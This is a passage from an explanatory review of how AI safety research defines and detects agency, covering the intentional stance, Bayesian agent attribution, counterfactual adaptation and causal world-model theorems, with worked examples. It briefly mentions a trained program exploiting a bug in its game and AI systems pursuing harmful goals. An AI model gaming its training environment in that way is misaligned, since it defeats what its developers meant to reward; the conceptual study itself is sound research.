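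The balance changes as a system gains more ways of sensing and acting. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), a summary of Dennett's views for AI safety researchers, recounts his thought experiment of improving a thermostat step by step. The basic mechanism could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that it has beliefs about temperature. Engineers could then give it several ways to learn about the temperature and let it close windows and order fuel. Each addition lengthens the list of rules that describes the thermostat, but its goal takes no longer to state. Dennett saw "no magic moment" at which the improved thermostat starts to represent the world. The Bayesian comparison has no such moment either, since its probability can take any value between 0 and 1.

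AlphaGo is at the other extreme. Its policy network takes a board position and returns a move. The full program also searches through possible continuations, but the network plays at a high level without that search. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the description "it wants to win at Go" is very short and predicts a great deal. Orseau and colleagues conclude that there may be strong reason to describe a system as an agent "even if it is entirely reactive".

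*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) likewise argues that anyone who considered only the low-level algorithms of current AI systems would miss much of what they can do. People already talk about these systems in terms of goals. Levine observes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

"Reactive" may also misdescribe what happens inside such a network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, without its search. In positions with a single best line of play, the researchers could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. Interfering with the activity on the squares of those future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice. *Understanding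 the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors can override this look-ahead. These findings would not change the network's score in the Bayesian comparison, which depends only on its moves.

### Translating one description into the other

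With four balloons, the experimenters could write down every goal by hand, but a general method must weight all possible rules and goals. Orseau and colleagues first consider Ray Solomonoff's 1964 weighting. It gives a rule the weight $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of a program that carries it out, so each extra bit halves the weight.

The distinction between agents and devices has a problem, because the device mixture already contains programs that plan. "Work out the best move for winning at Go, then play it" is one, since it turns inputs into outputs. Its length is that of a general planning program plus the goal. Once the observer has described the planner, she needs few more bits to describe any agent as a device, so the agent description can never be shorter by more than a fixed number of bits.

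Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing devices for computing time, which counts against slow planning programs. But the agent description isn't penalized for the time its planning takes, so almost everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they propose weighting goals by something like $2^{-2\ell}$ instead of $2^{-\ell}$, which would reduce the weight of a 10-bit goal from about one in a thousand to about one in a million. They don't derive the factor of two, and a different penalty could change how close cases are classified.

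The translation also works in the other direction. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) considered systems that act as if to maximise their chance of some success. They showed that for every deterministic policy there is an imagined environment and goal for which that policy is the only optimal one. We can always construct these by supposing that any departure from the policy permanently ends the system's chance of success. For example, running in circles is rational for a triangle if doing anything else would end its chance of success. The formal proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

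If every deterministic system is optimal for some goal, optimality alone cannot distinguish agents. McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and say that the Bayesian approach of Orseau and colleagues, among others, must overcome it. The natural defence is that a goal made to fit a system must spell out the system's whole behaviour, so it is no shorter than the rule it replaces. That defence depends entirely on penalising longer descriptions. McGregor and colleagues accept that such goals will rarely help to explain anything, but their own framework cannot rank one attribution above another. They suspect that the answer lies in the limits on a system's memory and reasoning.

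### Beliefs inside the machine

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask whether an observer can consistently interpret a system's internal states as beliefs, rather than comparing predictions. They assume that the observer already knows how the system works physically, which they admit is a strong assumption. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard kind of decision problem in which the world has a hidden state, actions change that state and earn rewards, and the decision-maker sees only indirect signals of the state.

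The system must be a machine that receives inputs, updates an internal state, and shows an output that depends only on that state. An interpretation assigns to each internal state $m$ a belief $\psi(m)$, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states of an imagined world. It must meet two conditions. When an input moves the machine from one state to another, the new state's belief must be what Bayes' rule would produce from the old one. And the machine's output $\omega(m)$ must be the best action given the belief:

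$$\omega(m) = \pi^*(\psi(m)),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy for the POMDP. Biehl and Virgo call the machine and the POMDP together an agent.

Their example adapts a problem that Edward Sondik published in 1978. The machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1. It shows output 1 when the number is below 0.1188 and output 2 otherwise. Suppose that the number is 0.5 and the machine receives input 1. Its update formula then gives

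$$\frac95 - \frac{72}{5 \times 0.5 + 60} = 0.648.$$

On its face this is arbitrary arithmetic. Now read the number as the probability that a hidden world is in state A rather than state B. In Sondik's problem, action 2 leaves the world in state A with probability 0.5 if it was there already and 0.4 if it was not, so the probability of A becomes 0.45. The signal that arrives has probability 0.9 in state A and 0.4 in state B. By Bayes' rule, the new belief in A should be

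$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.45}{0.9 \times 0.45 + 0.4 \times 0.55} = 0.648,$$

which is exactly the machine's new number. If it had received input 2 twice instead, the number would have fallen to 0.12 and then to about 0.105, and the machine would have changed its output.

An interpretation has to be consistent, but the imagined world need not resemble the real one. The machine's beliefs may all be false, and it never observes the rewards it supposedly pursues. Biehl and Virgo point out that even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which its internal states count as actions that influence the hidden world. These "actions" remain "confined to the interpretation". Their full definition of an agent does require outputs, but the outputs need not affect anything, so Sondik's machine would still qualify with its output wire cut.

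This makes their proposal a useful contrast to an effect-based definition. It could identify something that behaves like a reasoner before anyone connects it to the world, which might help safety researchers. But it requires the system's beliefs to follow Bayes' rule exactly, so a system that only approximates the rule fails, however capable it is. Orseau and colleagues' definition can tolerate mistakes and requires no knowledge of how the system works inside, but applying it requires seeing the system act.

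### Few choices and lucky accidents

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to the Bayesian comparison, one of which is that it cannot work when a system has very few possible behaviours. If the system makes a single yes-or-no choice, any rule for that choice is already so short that a goal cannot describe it more briefly.

Suppose the mouse on the icy floor always starts in the middle, always has the same view, and chooses right $n$ times in a row. With two possible moves and one situation, the device mixture assigns this behaviour a probability of $1/(n+1)$. Choosing right is the best way to reach the cheese, so the agent mixture assigns it the same probability. The probability that the mouse is an agent therefore stays at one half, however many trials there are. The two mixtures also assign equal probabilities if the mouse sometimes goes left.

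Observing the mouse in more varied situations breaks the tie. Suppose the mouse can see the cheese, which is on the left in five trials and on the right in five, and chooses correctly every time. The device mixture has to learn a separate habit for each side, so its probability is $1/6 \times 1/6 = 1/36$. The agent mixture covers both situations with one goal, so its probability is still 1/11. The probability that the mouse is an agent rises to $36/47 \approx 0.77$, and after a hundred such trials it reaches 0.96. The first objection therefore applies mainly to systems that we observe in only one kind of situation.

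Their other objection is that the comparison uses only what a system actually does, so it may count something as an agent when its behaviour is optimal by accident. Their example is the rock in the pipe. Suppose the rock has two imaginary outputs, stay and shift, and the water pressure is high in half the trials and low in the rest. The rock always stays, which is optimal for stopping the flow. The calculation is the same as for the mouse that sees the cheese, so after a hundred trials it gives a probability of 0.96 that the rock is an agent.

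That result depends on the simple device mixture from the gridworld, which learns a separate habit for each input. If we weight rules by length instead, the supposed goal has no advantage, because "always stay" is about as short as a rule can be. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) replace the mouse with a stone, and the goal has no advantage there either. The stone cannot move, so its optimal and random behaviour are identical. Both descriptions predict it perfectly, which leaves the probability at one half.

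A system is also unlikely to achieve a demanding goal by accident. A triangle moving at random has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of following a particular 20-step path. When behaviour is optimal across many varied situations, something has usually selected it, such as a designer, a training process or evolution. But the system may no longer respond to the goal that guided the selection. Kenton and colleagues would therefore ask whether it would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects, which the rock would not do.

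Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a related point in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. Arguments about catastrophic risk involve a prediction that an AI system will do something new and harmful once it is out in the world. A goal may fit everything the system has done so far, but none of those circumstances involved human extinction. Shah thinks that any reason to expect the fit to continue has to come from somewhere else, such as the system's mechanism, how its training favours some solutions over others, or empirical trends. jbkjr replied that we could also require the goal description to predict behaviour in new situations, and agreed that this would take further assumptions about how the system works.

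The gridworld has the same limitation. The balloons never move, so a triangle whose goal is the magenta balloon and one whose goal is the balloon's square would make the same moves and get the same score. Someone would have to move the balloon to tell them apart.

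## Would the system act differently if its actions had different effects?

Moving the balloon would show whether the triangle's route depends on where the route leads. Kenton and colleagues base their definition of an agent on experiments of this kind. They propose that agents are systems that "would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the ..." differently. A system with this property, counterfactual adaptation, may never be in a situation that reveals it, so even a complete record of its past behaviour might not show whether it has the property.

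### Acting for a reason

Kenton and colleagues want to separate systems that act for a reason from systems that are useful by accident. Take their example of a firm that sets its price to maximise profit, with some made-up numbers. The firm makes lamps for 20 dollars each and sells $100 - p$ of them at a price of $p$ dollars. Its profit is

$$(p - 20)(100 - p),$$

which is highest when $p = 60$. Now suppose that customers become twice as sensitive to price, so that the firm would sell only $100 - 2p$ lamps. Nobody buys at 60 dollars any more, and the best price is 35. A firm that charged 60 dollars for the sake of profit would cut its price once it learned of the change. A firm that charged 60 because the founder liked the number would have made the same profit beforehand, but it would have no reason to cut.

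The rock in the pipe is like the second firm, since it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

As with Mr Jones and the new turf, the test is fair only if the system can find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish changes made before a system settles on its policy from changes made afterwards. The system can take only the earlier changes into account.

A system that behaves differently when conditions change is an agent only if its response depends on what its actions achieve. In a wider pipe, the current might carry the rock away, but this would happen whether or not anything depended on the flow. The firm's response does depend on what its price achieves, because if the government guaranteed it a fixed profit at any price, it would have no reason to care how sensitive its customers were. The formal version of the definition includes a similar check, requiring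 that the response disappear when the action no longer affects anything.

### The thermostat and its designers

A thermostat is harder to classify. Suppose someone replaces the heater it controls with an air conditioner. The room is at 15 degrees and the setting is 20, so the thermostat switches the machine on. The room gets colder, which keeps the machine on. The thermostat responds to the temperature, but its rule for responding stays the same when its actions have different effects. An existing thermostat is therefore not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. However, if its designers had known that the machine would cool the room, they would probably have built in the opposite rule. The thermostat and the process that created it do adapt when taken together, so together they are an agent.

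The conclusion is the same for reinforcement learning. If a video game's controls are reversed, so that "left" moves the character right, a frozen policy will keep choosing "left" where it did before. A new policy trained with the reversed controls will learn to choose "right" instead. By this test, the training process is an agent, but the trained policy generally is not.

This conflicts with the conclusion of Orseau and colleagues, who saw strong reason to describe AlphaGo's policy network as an agent. If the rules of Go changed so that the player with less territory won, the frozen network would still try to surround more, because its input includes no information about the new rules. The disagreement is over whether a system is an agent if a goal predicts its actual moves, or only if it could also change its moves to pursue that goal when they had different results.

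Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider how a system came about may seem inconvenient, but they call it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This explains why a thermostat looks purposeful although it cannot adapt. The insight also has a practical use. If a program learns to exploit a bug in the game it trains on, and a developer fixes the bug and trains it again, the training process will favour whatever scores best in the repaired game, which could be another bug. Testing a copy that no longer learns would not reveal this.

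An obvious objection is that almost any useful object passes if its maker counts as part of the system. A plumber who cuts a stone to fit a pipe would have cut a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the plumber and the stone pass together, while an identical stone that fell in by chance fails. And since people are agents anyway, the result for the thermostat and its designers may reflect only the designers' agency. This objection can be partly answered. The rule that produced the particular output has to adapt, so a fallen stone still fails when a bystander is counted as part of the system, because the bystander had no influence on the stone's size. The objection is also weaker for reinforcement learning, where the training process can adapt a policy without a person choosing any of its actions.

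But the creation process is a poor guide to what a finished system will do next. If a thermostat's actions began to have different effects tonight, its designers would not be there to reverse its rule. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, on timescales that range from a person's to a species'. They borrow a ranking from Dennett, who distinguished agents that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. For example, a person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow warmer fur. Stating the timescale settles much of the dispute about the thermostat, because thermostats as a product line can adapt over years even though an installed one never will.

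### A frozen model that can read

A system can sometimes adapt even when its parameters are frozen. Suppose an engineer gives the thermostat a sensor that detects whether the machine it controls heats or cools, and a circuit that reverses the rule when the machine cools. If a cooler replaces the heater, nobody has to rebuild this thermostat, so it passes the test for that one change. A language model can get the same sort of information from text, which can describe almost any change.

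A language-model agent might have to free up space on a server without losing any records. It has one command to archive files and another to delete them. We then add a note to its prompt that the two commands have swapped functions, and the agent swaps how it uses them. Its weights haven't changed. Its policy hasn't changed either if "policy" means the complete function from the model's inputs to its outputs, but it has changed completely if "policy" means the rule for dealing with files in a given situation.

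Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, use a notation that accommodates both readings. They write an agent's behaviour as

$$\pi(d \mid \mathbf{pa}_D, \sigma),$$

where $d$ is the decision, $\mathbf{pa}_D$ is what the agent observes in the situation, and $\sigma$ is the change that has taken place in the environment. The whole function can stay fixed while each value of $\sigma$ picks out a different policy, $\pi_\sigma$. They are interested in agents that adapt without retraining, using only what they know of the environment and of the change, which is the position of a language model that reads the note.

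The second reading suits a definition of agency better. We could describe any system, including a person, as one fixed function of its entire history, so under the first reading no system would ever change its policy. Under the second reading, a language model with fixed weights can be an agent, and a frozen policy is ruled out only if it has no way of learning about the change. Kenton and colleagues note that humans are easy to test because we can tell them about a change in ordinary language. MacDermott and colleagues put language models on the highest of Dennett's levels, learning from others, partly because a prompt can teach them things.

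One such response would still be weak evidence, because the agent may have treated the note as an order and obeyed it without regard to the files. An experimenter could check by telling the agent that losing records no longer matters. If it swapped its commands to protect the records, it should then have less reason to swap them. An agent that ignores the note may care about the results but doubt that the note is true. If the note is false and the agent swaps its commands to protect the records, its behaviour still depends on the effects it expects, even though the actual effects are the opposite of what it intended.

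Passing the test for one change is also weak evidence that a system would pass it for others. MacDermott and colleagues propose recording which changes in the environment a system handles, to measure its robustness, and which changes in its goal it handles, to measure how easily someone can redirect it. Comparing the system's performance with and without a change shows how well it adapts.

### Targets, foresight and stronger requirements

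In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) starts from a whole physical system without assuming that it contains an agent. Flint calls the system optimising if it tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting points, called the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way.

One of Flint's examples is a short program that calculates the square root of two. It starts from a guess $x$ and repeatedly moves a small distance down the slope of $(x^2 - 2)^2$:

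$$x \leftarrow x - 0.001 \times 4x(x^2 - 2)$$

A guess of 1 becomes 1.004, and later guesses keep rising towards 1.414. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the next value is 2.916, and the guesses then fall back towards 1.414. A first guess of −1 leads to the negative root, and a first guess of 0 stays at 0 because the slope there is flat, so Flint's claim that the first guess can be any number is too broad.

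The program recovers from disturbances to its guess, but it does not adapt to a change in what its steps do. If someone changed the minus sign to a plus, every step would move the guess away from the root, and the program would keep taking the same steps, like the thermostat with the air conditioner. A ball in a valley is also an optimising system, as is the combination of a thermostat, a heater and a room, since the temperature recovers after someone opens a window. Flint's definition is therefore much broader than Kenton and colleagues'.

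Flint treats a ball and an agent as differing in degree. A barrier on a slope will stop a ball rolling to the bottom. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier, so the system with the robot withstands more kinds of disturbance. Flint also asks whether a tiny alteration could give the system a new target. Changing a few entries in the robot's memory could give it one, but no such alteration exists for the ball. Kenton and colleagues object that this does not settle which part of the system is the agent, since an intervention almost anywhere will change the outcome. Flint does not think every system has such a part. For example, a tree keeps growing upwards after losing some bark, but it makes no sense to ask which part of it does the optimising.

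Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described agents in *Saving Time* (2021) as a way for the future to influence the past. For example, Mr Jones turns on his sprinkler in the morning because of what it will do to the lawn by evening, so how grass responds to water helps to determine what he does before the grass responds. Kenton and colleagues say that this closely matches their definition. But in Garrabrant's account the influence runs through the agent's model of the future, whereas a mouse that learned by trial and error which way to run could pass Kenton and colleagues' test without predicting anything.

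Richard Ngo set a stricter standard in 2020, in which goal-directed systems have self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. Kenton and colleagues comment that such systems are agentic in a much stronger sense than theirs, and that each trait is open to interpretation. A mouse would probably not meet the criteria for self-awareness and scale. Ngo's list may describe the systems that safety researchers fear most, but counterfactual adaptation is easier to test experimentally. It also distinguishes the effects a system is trying to have from side effects, which a list of traits does not do by itself.

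### What an adaptable agent must know

Counterfactual adaptation is a property of behaviour, but it may still be evidence about what is inside a system. The theorem in Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", is much weaker than the claim that successful control requires a model, though people often cite it as proof of that claim. A regulator could satisfy the theorem by doing the same thing in every situation, which would require no knowledge.

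Richens and Everitt proved a stronger result. They consider an agent that makes one decision in an environment described by a causal model. Someone then changes the environment, for example by fixing, shifting or reversing the value of a variable, or by choosing at random among several such changes. The agent knows what the change is but cannot retrain. Its regret, $\delta$, is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. If the agent has zero regret under every such change, an observer who knows its utility function can reconstruct the causal model from its decisions. The reconstruction covers all the variables that influence the utility, including ones the agent never sees. If the regret is small but not zero, the observer gets an approximate model, which may miss some weak causal links and has errors that grow in proportion to $\delta$.

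The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. In one of Richens and Everitt's examples, a doctor who assesses patients' risk moves to a ward where they have all received a new treatment. Suppose, to simplify, that she has to label each patient "ill" or "well" with no further information, and scores 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. She knows that a proportion $p = 0.2$ of treated patients are ill, so she labels them all "well". An observer who doesn't know $p$ can discover it by describing a mixed ward to her. A fraction $q$ of the patients come from the treated ward, and the rest come from a ward where everybody is ill. The probability that a given patient is ill is then

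$$qp + (1 - q).$$

The observer lowers $q$ until the doctor switches to "ill", which she does when this probability reaches one half. If she switches at $q = 0.625$, the observer can calculate that

$$p = 1 - \frac{1}{2q} = 0.2.$$

The observer can then repeat the procedure for untreated patients. If the answer is different, the treatment affects the illness. Richens and Everitt do this for each variable in turn, holding the others fixed, to recover the arrows of the causal model and the associated probabilities.

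The theorem requires the agent to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, whereas Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it adapts to some change in its effects. The thermostat with the extra sensor adapts to only one change, so the theorem implies very little about what information it holds. The theorem also requires that no single policy is best in every environment, and it excludes a few finely tuned cases, such as a variable that increases the spread of the utility without changing its average.

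The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not influence the parts of the environment that determine the agent's utility, which is awkward for an effect-based definition. A doctor's label meets this condition because it does not make anyone ill or well, but a prescription would not. As stated, the theorem therefore excludes most of the actions that worry safety researchers. Richens and Everitt expected it to extend to these actions, since they had made the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, according to its title, reaches the same conclusion "even under mediation", meaning when decisions do act through the environment.

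The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the same information as a causal model, not that the agent has a component that works as one. An enormous table listing the best decision for every possible change would satisfy the theorem, although whoever compiled the table would have needed the causal knowledge. The theorem therefore limits what an adaptable agent can be ignorant of, but not how the agent is built. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for any utility function over the same environment. This is only partly good for safety, because knowledge a system acquired while pursuing a harmless goal would be equally useful for a harmful one.

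### Many goals in one world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents that do change their surroundings. Here the goals vary and the environment stays the same. It has a finite number of states, the agent can see the current one, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between two sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance.

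An observer can then use the agent's choices to estimate the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.22 when $n$ is 11 and 0.07 when $n$ is 101. Agents that can carry out longer sequences must therefore have more accurate information about the world, even if they fail fairly often.

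The proof again uses the point at which the system's choice switches. Suppose that a door opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it. The observer tells the robot to push it ten times and lets it choose whether the goal is for the door to open at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. The robot's actions show which goal it has picked. The chance of at most six openings is 0.35 and the chance of at most seven is 0.62, so an ideal robot picks "more than $r$" when $r$ is six and "at most $r$" when $r$ is seven. It would switch at that point only if the door's true probability of opening were between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred pushes and a switch at seventy, the range narrows to 0.694 to 0.704.

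Richens and colleagues tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption about competence. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with low average error when the agent did well on average at long sequences of subgoals.

They also found an exception. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action does not need a world model, even if it always acts perfectly. It has to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. The mouse, for example, should go right whether the cheese is there nine times in ten or six times in ten.

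As in the earlier theorem, the policy contains the information, but nothing shows that the agent uses it to plan. The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) has since addressed settings where it does not.

Comparing the two theorems, Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in the same environment. For example, a system that has learned how a barometer and the weather vary together could use that knowledge for many goals without knowing which one affects the other. It would go wrong only if someone started moving the barometer's needle by hand. A system can therefore achieve many different goals and still fail to adapt when its actions have different effects, so testing it on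 a wide range of tasks is no substitute for testing adaptation directly.

### Adding a model to the definition

In the theorems, having a model follows from competence, whereas *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) makes it part of the definition of agency. The paper starts from Kenton and colleagues' criterion, adding the words "if they were aware", and defines "functional agency" by three conditions. The system generates actions toward an objective, represents how actions relate to outcomes, and, when that relationship changes, adapts in a way that maintains or improves its performance.

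The second condition describes the system's internals, so functional agency is no longer defined purely by effects. The condition would exclude a mouse that adapts only by trial and error, if such a mouse represents nothing about outcomes. For a system that adapts to a very wide range of changes, the condition may be redundant, because Richens and Everitt's theorem already implies that the system contains information about outcomes. The condition matters most for narrow systems, where it is also hardest to check from outside. The definition does handle the false note about the file commands, because it requires adaptation to changes in the system's own model of outcomes, and a false note can change that model while the world stays the same.

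Miehling and colleagues treat each condition as a matter of degree and rate five kinds of system:

| System | Generating actions | Model of outcomes | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | From the current reading | None | None |
| Self-driving car | From an estimated state | Effects of interventions | To context |
| Robotic gripper | From an estimated state | Effects of interventions | By updating its parameters |
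| Language model | From the session so far | Correlations | To context |
| Human | From flexible knowledge and beliefs | Counterfactuals | By reflecting on its own methods |

They rate the thermostat without its designers, so it fails on adaptation, as it does for Kenton and colleagues. They credit the language model with adapting within a conversation while its parameters stay fixed, which supports the reading of "policy" under which a frozen model can be an agent. Their rating of the language model's own model of outcomes is more doubtful. They credit it only with correlations between prompts and responses, and rank it below a self-driving car. But by Richens and Everitt's theorem, if a language model made good decisions under a wide enough range of announced changes, its policy would have to contain an approximate causal model, and correlations would not be enough to explain those decisions.

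## How can agents be found in a causal model?

In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turned counterfactual adaptation into an experimental procedure. An experimenter starts with a list of variables and ways to intervene on them, without knowing which variables are decisions. She ends with a game graph, a diagram that shows which variables are decisions, which are utilities, and which agent they belong to. Researchers already drew such diagrams by hand to work out what a system would have an incentive to do. Kenton and colleagues explain that the diagrams can expose risks before anyone trains the system. But a diagram that misrepresents the training setup can give false reassurance.

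### Variables and the rules behind them

An object-level variable is something that happens in one round of a situation, such as where the mouse ends up on the ice. A mechanism variable is the rule that governs it, such as how slippery the ice is. Each object-level variable $X$ has exactly one mechanism variable, written $\tilde X$. A decision's mechanism variable is its policy. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) introduced models with both kinds of variable for games with known players. Kenton and colleagues removed the labels that mark variables as decisions or utilities, since those are what they want to discover.

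The distinction is clearest when a situation repeats. Suppose the experimenter puts the mouse on the ice every day. She intervenes on an object-level variable if she pushes the mouse to the left on one day, and on a mechanism if she permanently resurfaces the ice. The mouse can learn about the new surface from one day to the next. To measure the mouse's policy, she waits until it has stopped learning, then records its choices over many days.

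Causal models usually have no arrows between mechanisms. For example, the law that relates altitude to temperature is the same in every country, whatever the local mountains are like. Agents are an exception, because their policies respond to the rules that determine what their actions achieve.

An arrow from the cheese's location rule to the mouse's policy may seem to run backwards in time, since the mouse chooses before it finds the cheese. Kenton and colleagues explain such arrows with the example of a program that repeatedly picks a slot machine. The machine's payout rule affects yesterday's winnings, which affect today's policy. If we leave yesterday out of the diagram, the arrow runs directly from the payout rule to the policy.

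The procedure also needs a way to stop a variable from depending on its causes. Kenton and colleagues call this a structural mechanism intervention, called "cutting" here. To cut the mouse's position off from its choice, the experimenter could make the ice so slick that the mouse slides left or right with equal probability, whichever way it runs. The change has to last so that the mouse can adapt to it.

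### Algorithm 1: drawing the arrows

Algorithm 1 has three steps.

1. Choose two variables, $W$ and $V$. Hold all the others fixed and vary $W$. If the probabilities of $V$ change for any setting of the others, draw an arrow from $W$ to $V$. Do this for every ordered pair, including the mechanism variables.
2. For each arrow from one mechanism $\tilde W$ to another $\tilde V$, find the variables that $W$ directly affects and cut them off from $W$. Then vary $\tilde W$ again. If $\tilde V$ still responds, label the arrow "terminal". This is a value check: it shows whether $W$ matters for its own sake or only for what it leads to.
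3. Restore those links, and instead cut off the variables that $V$ directly affects. Vary $\tilde W$ once more. If $\tilde V$ still responds, remove the label. This is a purpose check: if $V$ is a decision, its policy should stop responding once the decision has no effects.

In a discussion below Kenton and colleagues' summary of the paper, Kenton estimated that the work grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs does grow at that rate, but the number of experiments grows faster, because the experimenter has to try every combination of settings for the other variables to rule out an arrow between two of them. With 20 two-valued variables, there are $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ combinations for a single pair. Faster methods exist, though they usually need extra assumptions about the system.

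### The mouse on ice

The mouse example has three object-level variables: the mouse's choice $D$, its position $X$, and its utility $U$. The mechanism $\tilde X$ is the probability $p$ that the mouse ends up on the side it chose, which is 0.75. The mechanism $\tilde U$ is the probability $q$ that the cheese is on the right, which is 0.9. The mechanism $\tilde D$ is the mouse's policy.

In this notation, a mouse that runs right gets the cheese with probability

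$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.70,$$

as before, and a mouse that runs left gets it with probability 0.30. The experimenter now changes the mechanisms:

| Change | $p$ | $q$ | Cheese if it runs right | Cheese if it runs left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Move the cheese | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Make the mouse usually slip | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
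| Cut position off from choice | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |
| Cut position off from choice and move the cheese | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |
| Cut cheese off from position | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |
| Cut cheese off from position and make the mouse usually slip | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |

Moving the cheese changes the mouse's policy, so the experimenter draws an arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$. Changing the ice so that the mouse usually slips also changes its policy, so she draws another from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$. She also finds the ordinary arrows from $D$ to $X$ and from $X$ to $U$, and an arrow from each mechanism to the variable it governs. She finds no arrow from $D$ to $U$, because once she fixes the mouse's position, its choice doesn't affect whether it gets the cheese. No arrows point to $\tilde X$ or $\tilde U$, because the mouse's habits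 don't alter the ice or move the cheese.

She then checks the two arrows that point to the policy. The utility $U$ affects nothing else in the model, so she has nothing to cut for the value check on the arrow from $\tilde U$, and that arrow becomes terminal. For the purpose check, she makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. The mouse now has an even chance of getting the cheese whatever it does, so moving the cheese no longer gives it a reason to change its policy, and the other arrow keeps its label.

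The arrow from $\tilde X$ fails the value check because the mouse values its position only as a means of getting cheese. When the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets cheese, the mouse has an even chance of success on either side and no reason to respond to the ice.

### Algorithm 2: reading off the agents

Algorithm 2 requires no further experiments. Wherever a terminal arrow runs from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$, the experimenter marks $V$ as a decision and $W$ as a utility. Object-level variables that are neither are chance variables. Two decisions or utilities belong to the same agent if a chain of terminal arrows links them, regardless of the arrows' directions.

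The mouse example has one terminal arrow, from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$, so the choice is a decision, the cheese is the utility and the position is a chance variable, as we would expect. If the mouse always ran right and could no longer learn, the experimenter would find no arrows between the mechanisms, and so no agent.

Kenton and colleagues' Algorithm 3 works in the opposite direction. It takes a game graph and lists the mechanisms to which each policy should respond. A developer who has drawn a graph from a system's design could use the algorithm to predict the results of experiments, then run them to test those predictions.

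### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Theorem 1 states that Algorithms 1 and 2 together recover the correct game graph, with every arrow, decision, utility and agent in its right place, under five assumptions:

1. Each agent has at least one decision and one utility. Chains of arrows lead from its decisions to its utilities and tie them into a single group, and no two agents share a utility.
2. After any change of mechanism, every agent adopts the best possible policy, given the policies of the others.
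3. When several policies are equally good, an agent always chooses among them by the same fixed order.
4. Terminal arrows point only to the mechanisms of decisions.
5. The experimenter can make any variable respond to its direct causes in any way she likes.

The proof shows how she can detect any decision. She makes each variable between the decision and the utility copy the one before it, so the decision's full effect reaches the utility. In the mouse example, she does this by setting $p$ to 1. The mouse then runs right when she sets $q$ to 1, and left when she reverses the utility by setting $q$ to 0. The fifth assumption ensures that she can make these changes, and the second ensures that the agent responds to them.

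Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption the most restrictive and the others more benign. For learned systems, the second and fifth look harder to satisfy, because a trained neural network can't be expected to find the best policy after every possible change. A network that adapts poorly to small changes may still be easy to identify, since one clear response is enough to draw an arrow. However, the purpose check requires that a policy *not* respond once its decision has no effects. Suppose that the mouse on the slick ice keeps running, out of habit, towards the side where the cheese usually is. Its policy still changes when the experimenter moves the cheese, so she removes the terminal label and concludes that the mouse is not an agent, even though it does pursue the cheese.

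Training is also noisy. A network trained twice in the same environment, with different random starting values, may learn two different policies. An experimenter would need to decide how large a difference counts as a response, and the theorem assumes she knows the exact probabilities.

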